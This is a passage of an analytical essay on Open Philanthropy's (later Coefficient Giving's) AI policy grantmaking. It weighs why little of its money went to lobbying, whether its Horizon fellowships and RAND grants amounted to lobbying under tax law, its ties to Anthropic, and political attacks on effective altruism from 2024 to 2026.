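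The ratio of researchers to advocates would fall to 2.2 if all five borderline cases were advocacy experts and rise to 8.6 if all five were researchers. Researchers outnumber advocates either way, but "nearly four" is less precise than it sounds. Green-Lowe also included jobs that Longview had advertised but not yet filled.

The census pools five funders that behaved differently, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave money to CAIP, so the census doesn't show that researchers favour other researchers. Grantmakers can also ask for outside advice. One defender of Open Philanthropy said it worked closely with many experienced policy people in Washington, and that a team of about ten can't employ an expert in everything. Green-Lowe answered that most of those contacts were think tank researchers who had never had to win a politician's vote. He also thought an outside adviser was easier to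 ignore than a colleague.

Hazell (2026) described a simpler problem, a shortage of staff, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, which looks back on his two and a half years in the funder's AI governance team. He regularly saw proposals that might have been good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly. He estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants full-time, directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

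But a lack of grantmakers also held back Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, according to Peter Favaloro, who worked on them. A general shortage can explain why the funder gave less to AI than it might have, but not why so little of the money went to lobbying.

Assessing a lobbying group takes knowledge of Congress and confidential conversations about who is respected there. A busy team without that knowledge might well set such applications aside and fund research proposals it can judge quickly. Open Philanthropy had staff who knew how to fund lobbying in housing and criminal justice, but they would not necessarily have known which AI groups were good.

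### What the donors would pay for

Muehlhauser's 2024 post also called for more AI policy work that would engage conservatives, since most people in the field leaned left. He said his team regularly recommended such work to "several funders". A reader noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures.

Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy and might shift, and that they were far from excluding everything even slightly right of centre. Good Ventures still funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, such as Horizon's fellowships.

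This is strong evidence that the donors' preferences limited the funder's AI policy grants, because it comes from the person who had to work within them. The restriction concerned political leaning rather than lobbying, so it would have affected some charities too. It might be the reason for the unexplained exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation.

People disagree about how much harm the restriction did. Muehlhauser said that in the past year his team had helped to move tens of millions of dollars from sources other than Good Ventures to work on AI and other catastrophic risks. He also said that good proposals for right-of-centre work were scarcer than money.

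A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 per cent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, so other donors could not make up for what it refused to fund. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, including for his own team. The critic conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI policy. But Muehlhauser acknowledged in his post that the other donors declined most of what his team recommended.

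The email to CAIP described the opposite shortage, in which several advocacy groups were doing great work but there were not enough donors to fund them all. Both statements can be true, since donors may have been ready to support a good conservative think tank while having little money for 501(c)(4) organisations of any political leaning.

Moskovitz and Tuna evidently had no objection to lobbying in general, since the Action Fund had spent millions on groups that lobbied in other fields. Something about AI, or about the particular groups asking for money, seems to have made the donors or their advisers more careful. (Some critics suspect the donors' financial stake in Anthropic, which is a separate question.)

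Hazell wrote more generally that a grantmaker sometimes can't support good work because the funders have firm preferences against it. He had not found this a huge problem himself, but knew others who had much bigger issues with it.

### How small was the share, and what did other funders do?

Williams estimated that less than 2 per cent of publicly reported AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, meaning the kind that 501(c)(4) organisations do. His figure covers the whole field, including technical research, and he called it very rough. Many grants are never published, and political grants are especially likely to stay private.

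After allowing for that, he was 90 per cent confident that the share lay between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone familiar with the field gave him a best guess of 2.5 per cent, which would be about $20 million a year out of $800 million. But he thought the total could be anything from $400 million to $2 billion. At the extremes of both ranges, spending on direct advocacy could have been as low as $4 million or as high as $300 million. The estimate supports the claim that advocacy got a small share, but it is too uncertain to show whether that share was 2 per cent or several times that.

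It also leaves out lobbying by charities, and a group's legal form is a poor guide to its activities. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, a post urging donors to fund lobbying instead, drew a similar objection from a reader who listed charities that do advocacy.

Williams also reviewed what the main funders had done about 501(c)(4) groups by 2025:

| Funder | Record on 501(c)(4) groups |
|---|---|
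| Open Philanthropy | One publicly listed AI grant, to ARI |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several grants, including to CAIP, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| Future of Life Institute | Has its own 501(c)(4) organisation and funded Encode |
| Longview Philanthropy | No publicly listed grants, but it doesn't publish most of its grants |
| Founders Pledge | Excludes them from its AI recommendations and its global risks fund |
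| Long-Term Future Fund | Apparently none |

The funder's tax returns show 2023 grants to IFP Action that are missing from its public list. The funder did more than most of the others in the table. Its grants to ARI, for both 501(c)(4) and charitable work, were so large that *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* repeated Williams's advice that ARI was less short of money than other groups.

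The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose best-known donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was worried about the same risks and chose to back several lobbying groups at once, but it announced in 2025 that it would put limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) organisations.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, shortly after its final decision on CAIP, Open Philanthropy hired Melanie Harris, whom Green-Lowe called a genuine political expert. He welcomed the hire but thought one or two such people were too few to judge a whole field's proposals. Williams reported that the funder seemed open to applications from anyone wanting to start an organisation to train advocates. He knew of more than ten programmes that trained AI safety researchers and none that led directly into advocacy.

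The funder may have partly created that gap. After years of paying to train researchers, it could choose from many more researchers than experienced lobbyists, which made further research grants easier to justify.

The published grants for 2025 show little sign of a shift. Of the 158 listed under Coefficient Giving's AI fund, only three appear to have been for policy work of any kind. This counts grants, not dollars, and could easily miss general support for think tanks.

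In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the amount it directed from donors other than Good Ventures. If some of those donors are willing to give without a tax deduction, or to support conservative groups, Good Ventures' preferences will matter less.

Since Caleb Watney joined in July 2026, the funder has also had a senior leader with long experience in Washington. If it turns down the next group like CAIP, it will find it harder to blame a lack of political expertise.

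## Is paying for research and fellowships a way of lobbying under another name?

A Senate office that wants to write an AI bill needs research to rely on and staff who understand the subject. A private foundation can help pay for both with tax-deductible money, but it would owe a penalty tax if it paid someone to ask the same office to support the bill. Critics of Open Philanthropy say it gained more influence through this kind of help than it could have through lobbyists.

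The strongest version of the charge is that a donor can influence policy without giving anyone orders. It can pick experts who already share its worries, help them into government and leave them to give honest advice. Lawmakers then hear a lot about AI causing a catastrophe and less about biased or intrusive AI systems, because nobody with as much money has paid for experts on those problems. If influence works this way, a funder can't rebut the charge by saying that it never told anyone what to think.

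Jason Matheny, who now heads the think tank RAND, described something similar in a 2017 talk on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* reports that he told effective altruists there was "low-hanging fruit" for them in government, where even fairly junior people could have great influence. He also recommended working for contractors and think tanks. A RAND spokesperson said that Matheny is interested in encouraging talented young people to enter public service. Matheny was giving career advice rather than describing a funder's plan, but Open Philanthropy later gave large sums to both research organisations he went on to lead.

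### Horizon's fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* brought the charge to a wide audience in October 2023. Fortune (2023) repeated it more strongly, writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's main allies on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was working on a plan to license AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for congressional committees and the Departments of Defense,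 Homeland Security and State.

The placements are well documented, as is the nearly $3 million that Open Philanthropy set aside in 2022 for the first group. The fellows' effect on legislation is mostly inferred. Politico had photographs of two fellows at a closed Senate meeting on AI and found a web page where Open Philanthropy said fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation", but Politico did not trace a provision of any bill to a fellow.

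Heinrich's spokesperson said that senior aides supervised his fellow, and Young's said that his fellow had little to do with AI policy. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on matters related to the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesperson, said that Horizon's founders at first ran the fellowship as consultants to the funder, but that even then the funder took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows.

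The denial about screening is a little hard to reconcile with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks and the long-term effects of technology. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. People can be interested in a risk without thinking it likely, so both statements may be true, but this invitation probably did not attract a representative sample of AI experts.

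Two years later, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* examined fellows' work on export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips to China. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that runs them. Senator Jim Banks hosted a fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give US customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

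The same article includes evidence that the fellows were not a disciplined bloc. Horizon had placed them in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, and some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing heavy regulation.

In *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Founders Pledge recommends Horizon to donors and says that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. A supporter would see this as a success, but to a critic it means that a year or two of donor money can affect who works in government for much longer.

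### Is a fellow a lobbyist?

Under tax law, a message to a legislator is lobbying if it takes a view on specific legislation. A fellow who drafts a bill at a senator's request is doing the senator's work, and is not conveying Horizon's view, because Horizon takes no position on the bill. The drafting is therefore probably not lobbying by Horizon.

This is a reading of the general definition, not an IRS ruling on Horizon, and a strict lawyer might disagree. If the fellow visits other offices to win support for the bill, a charity is paying the salary of someone who asks legislators to back specific legislation. Horizon could answer that the fellow speaks for the senator, but not if Horizon had told the fellow what to argue for.

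Even then, Horizon would not necessarily have broken the law, because a public charity may do some lobbying. If it had made the 501(h) election and spent $11.8 million in a year, the amount Good Ventures gave it in 2023, it could have spent up to $740,000 of that on lobbying. That would probably cover several fellows' salaries.

Good Ventures Foundation has even more protection because its 2023 grant was for general support. It would owe tax on fellows' lobbying only if it had agreed with Horizon that the money was for that purpose. Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner reported such an agreement. Telling applicants that they may help draft legislation is not an agreement to promote a particular bill.

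The fellowship's first year is harder to assess because Horizon's founders were still consultants to Open Philanthropy and had no organisation yet that could pay the fellows. If Good Ventures had paid the fellows directly, it would have needed the IRS to approve the selection procedure in advance. Levine's account does not identify who paid the fellows.

Fellows at federal agencies raise fewer tax questions, because arguing for a stricter agency rule or export control is not usually lobbying.

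### RAND and the executive order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies developing certain powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

RAND acknowledges that it contributed. Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, relied on Politico's report in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND's spokesperson had described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

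Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee. This is weaker evidence than the drafts. The official testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, and the White House may well have settled much of it by then. Other experts could also have made the same recommendations.

RAND told Fox News in 2025 that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise at policymakers' request. This is consistent with his remark at the meeting if he was describing his colleagues' work. The statement does not establish how much of the text the researchers wrote.

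The order is harder still to connect to Open Philanthropy, which gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to spend at Matheny's discretion. Open Philanthropy says he put it towards a training programme and a fund for research that would help policymakers. A further $10.5 million followed in October. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists four uses for that gift, including a graduate school and a centre for China studies, none of which is work on an executive order.

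The October gift came too late to pay for much of the drafting. The April gift could have paid for some of it, although neither Cruz nor Politico showed that it did. RAND's spokesperson said strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. But a grant for giving policymakers the information they need also covers helping officials write an order, so the funder could have got the kind of result it hoped for without mentioning the order to RAND.

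None of this was lobbying under the tax rules, because an executive order is not an act of a legislature. RAND could have written the whole order and argued for it one-sidedly without using any of its lobbying allowance. Good Ventures could even have earmarked a grant for that work.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers executive orders, but it exempts written answers to officials' requests for specific information. RAND says policymakers asked for its help, though it is debatable whether pages of draft text count as "information" under that exemption.

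After the controversy, Open Philanthropy gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025.

### A licensing plan for Congress

Politico's October article also describes a lesser-known episode that comes much closer to lobbying. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and said it was "not a RAND report". RAND confirmed the email and said he wanted the proposal kept private because it was unfinished.

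Politico indicates that Alstott's document recommended a detailed licensing plan. If so, sending the document to congressional staffers was direct lobbying unless an exception applied, because such a plan is a specific proposal.

The exception for nonpartisan analysis might have covered the document if it dealt fairly with the case against licensing. Sending it to both parties would help it qualify, but asking people not to circulate it wouldn't. The exception for technical advice requires a written request from a committee, and messages to 40 individual staffers do not appear to be a response to such a request.

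It is also unclear whose lobbying it would have been. Alstott's remark that the proposal was not a RAND report suggests he may have been acting for himself, though RAND would find that harder to argue if he wrote it during paid hours. As a charity, RAND may lobby up to a limit, and a few weeks of one scientist's time would be very unlikely to exceed it. Good Ventures would owe tax only if it had earmarked money for the lobbying, and Open Philanthropy's description of the April gift doesn't mention legislation.

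Matheny later recommended licensing to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Testimony is not lobbying if the committee requested it in writing, and an article for the general public is not lobbying unless it includes a call to action. People at RAND could therefore press for the same law in testimony, in the press and in private, and only the private advocacy was likely to count as lobbying.

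### What the public could see

The word "covertly" is only partly fair. Horizon named fellows and their host offices on its website, and Politico used those entries for its investigation. Open Philanthropy published its gifts to RAND, including the amounts and the name of the person who recommended them.

Levine would not tell Politico how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since the first grant, and Zwetsloot did not answer when asked what share of Horizon's money still came from it. Good Ventures' tax return eventually showed the $11.8 million for 2023. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which sponsors donor-advised funds, has given Horizon millions more, according to the Washington Examiner. Sponsors of these funds do not have to reveal which donors recommended their grants.

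Government records have gaps too. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, sometimes while continuing to pay them. In a letter to the Transportation Department, Cruz noted that agencies don't have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Congress could require them to do so without changing the tax rules.

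However, donors do not always pay for staff loaned to the government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to examine Ben Buchanan's case. Matheny, then a White House official, brought him in from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy had funded almost entirely. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan, but the government reimbursed the university every month.

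Buchanan helped design the restrictions on chip exports. He told the newspaper that he followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. According to the article, his links to CSET do not show that its donors dictated his views, since donors often support people who already agree with them. That is fair to Buchanan, but the strongest form of the charge assumes that donors gain influence by supporting people who already agree with them.

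David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that appeared independent. The comparison is somewhat apt, because an office can know that Horizon pays its fellow without knowing who funds Horizon.

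### The Anthropic connection

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the AI industry was placing its own staffers in Congress, and called this a conflict of interest. Horizon is not an AI company, so his argument depends on Open Philanthropy's links to AI companies, the closest of which are with Anthropic.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He told Politico in 2023 that any returns would go back into philanthropy. The Washington Examiner reported that his stake had grown to roughly $500 million by 2025, when he transferred it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

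In October 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's AI governance grantmaking, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's former chief executive and its director of AI strategy at the time, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2023 Matheny had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company.

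The $10.5 million gift to RAND in October 2023 therefore had people who helped oversee Anthropic on both sides, since Muehlhauser recommended it and Matheny decided how to spend it. Levine said that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Those replies address personal profit but not loyalty to the company, which could affect someone's judgement even without a financial interest.

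Critics say the policies Open Philanthropy favours would also help Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it. Levine replied that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones building less dangerous systems. His reply is plausible if licensing covers only those advanced models, but a broader scheme could have the effect Raji describes.

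The record doesn't fit the theory well. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy later refused to fund the Center for AI Policy, whose model bill was in effect a licensing scheme. Anthropic does support chip export controls, but so do many people who worry about China and have no connection to the company.

Some people who wanted more lobbying suspect the opposite, that the Anthropic stake made the funder too cautious about regulation. The stake can explain both complaints only if the funder backed just the rules Anthropic liked, and nobody has shown that pattern across its grants.

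Moving the shares to charity removes most of the worry about Moskovitz getting richer, but the funder still has a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If Anthropic does well, the charity has more to give away, and $500 million is about half of what Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Stan (2026) makes a broader version of this point in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Alexander Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Independent scrutiny of AI companies could then depend on those companies' share prices.

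Berger's figure is a projection for all of American philanthropy, and Coefficient Giving may get little of the money. But it now seeks other donors, and many of the most likely ones own shares in the companies that its grantees study and want to regulate. This seems a more serious long-term conflict of interest than Moskovitz's original investment.

### Whose experts does government hear?

Even a lawful and fully disclosed grant might be an unfair use of wealth. The best defence of the fellowships is that Congress needs the help. Zwetsloot said government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists do not overpower them. He said he hoped programmes like his would become unnecessary. He and Levine pointed to other organisations that pay for technology fellows in Congress, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of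 Science.

The industry's spending supports his view. Spending on AI lobbying reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). That is about 11 times Good Ventures' 2023 grant to Horizon. The comparison is rough, because a fellow who works in an office for a year may have more influence than many visits from lobbyists.

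Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried more about Congress's attention than about money. He told Politico that Congress might deal with AI once and then move on, so time spent on distant catastrophes could leave existing harms unaddressed. Civil rights groups held their own briefing for Congress in September 2023, but Raji thought that Open Philanthropy's network had more money and was better organised.

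RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. RAND researchers later concluded that AI could cause human extinction, but that doing so would be extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. This is evidence that donors did not control RAND's findings, but it is less informative about whether they influenced its choice of subject.

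Other wealthy people have used similar methods. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office while he was heavily invested in AI companies. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that technology leaders including Mark Zuckerberg persuaded President Trump in May 2026 not to sign an executive order on AI. Like RAND's work on Biden's order, their effort was not an attempt to influence legislation.

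These comparisons make it hard to single out Open Philanthropy, but they do not show that the practice is fair. Donors to a foundation get a tax deduction, so other taxpayers in effect help pay for the experts those donors choose. Congress refuses to subsidise most lobbying this way, but it does subsidise fellowships that may place a donor's preferred expert with the staff who write a bill. There is a reasonable case for that subsidy when the expert answers to the host office, and a stronger one if the public can easily find out who paid.

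### Inquiries and attacks from 2024 to 2026

On 1 July 2024 Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation to ask about AI staff on loan from outside organisations, which the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* called an investigation. Cruz named Moskovitz and cited a press report that he was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz then claimed that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside", treating a philanthropist's fellows as the companies' agents.

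In a September letter, Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the executive order and to name the staff involved. Much of the letter concerned online censorship rather than philanthropy. As a member of the minority party, he could request documents but could not force anyone to hand them over.

Later that year Cruz wrote to the Justice Department, asking it to investigate whether foreign organisations had broken the law that requires agents of foreign interests to register. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group to which the Action Fund gave $400,000 in 2024. The letter does not show whether the department opened an investigation.

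The attacks resumed under President Trump, who revoked Biden's order in his first days back in office. In the Fox News article in September 2025, an unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of deliberately placing people in government who shared his fears about AI. A year later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about AI.

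Senior officials have also attacked effective altruism. In mid-September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and his under secretary Emil Michael has called its ideology "dangerous". None of these remarks mentioned Coefficient Giving or its grants.

Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics consider the attacks on effective altruism a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. Opponents of regulation can use the movement's unpopular associations to discredit worries that many people outside it share. In one poll, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The critics have a point about the slogans, but the more specific questions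 of who paid for fellows and how much the public could find out remain unanswered.

The most serious threat to nonprofits in 2026 was to their tax exemptions. In August the New York Post reported that Treasury officials were reviewing the tax-exempt status of groups including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center, and planning for possible revocations. Senators objected in a letter of 2 September, pointing out that federal law forbids senior executive branch officials from asking the IRS to audit a particular taxpayer (Senate Finance Committee, 2026).

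The senators' list of organisations does not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. No IRS or congressional inquiry into either one's tax status appears to have become public by early December 2026, though the IRS normally keeps audits confidential.
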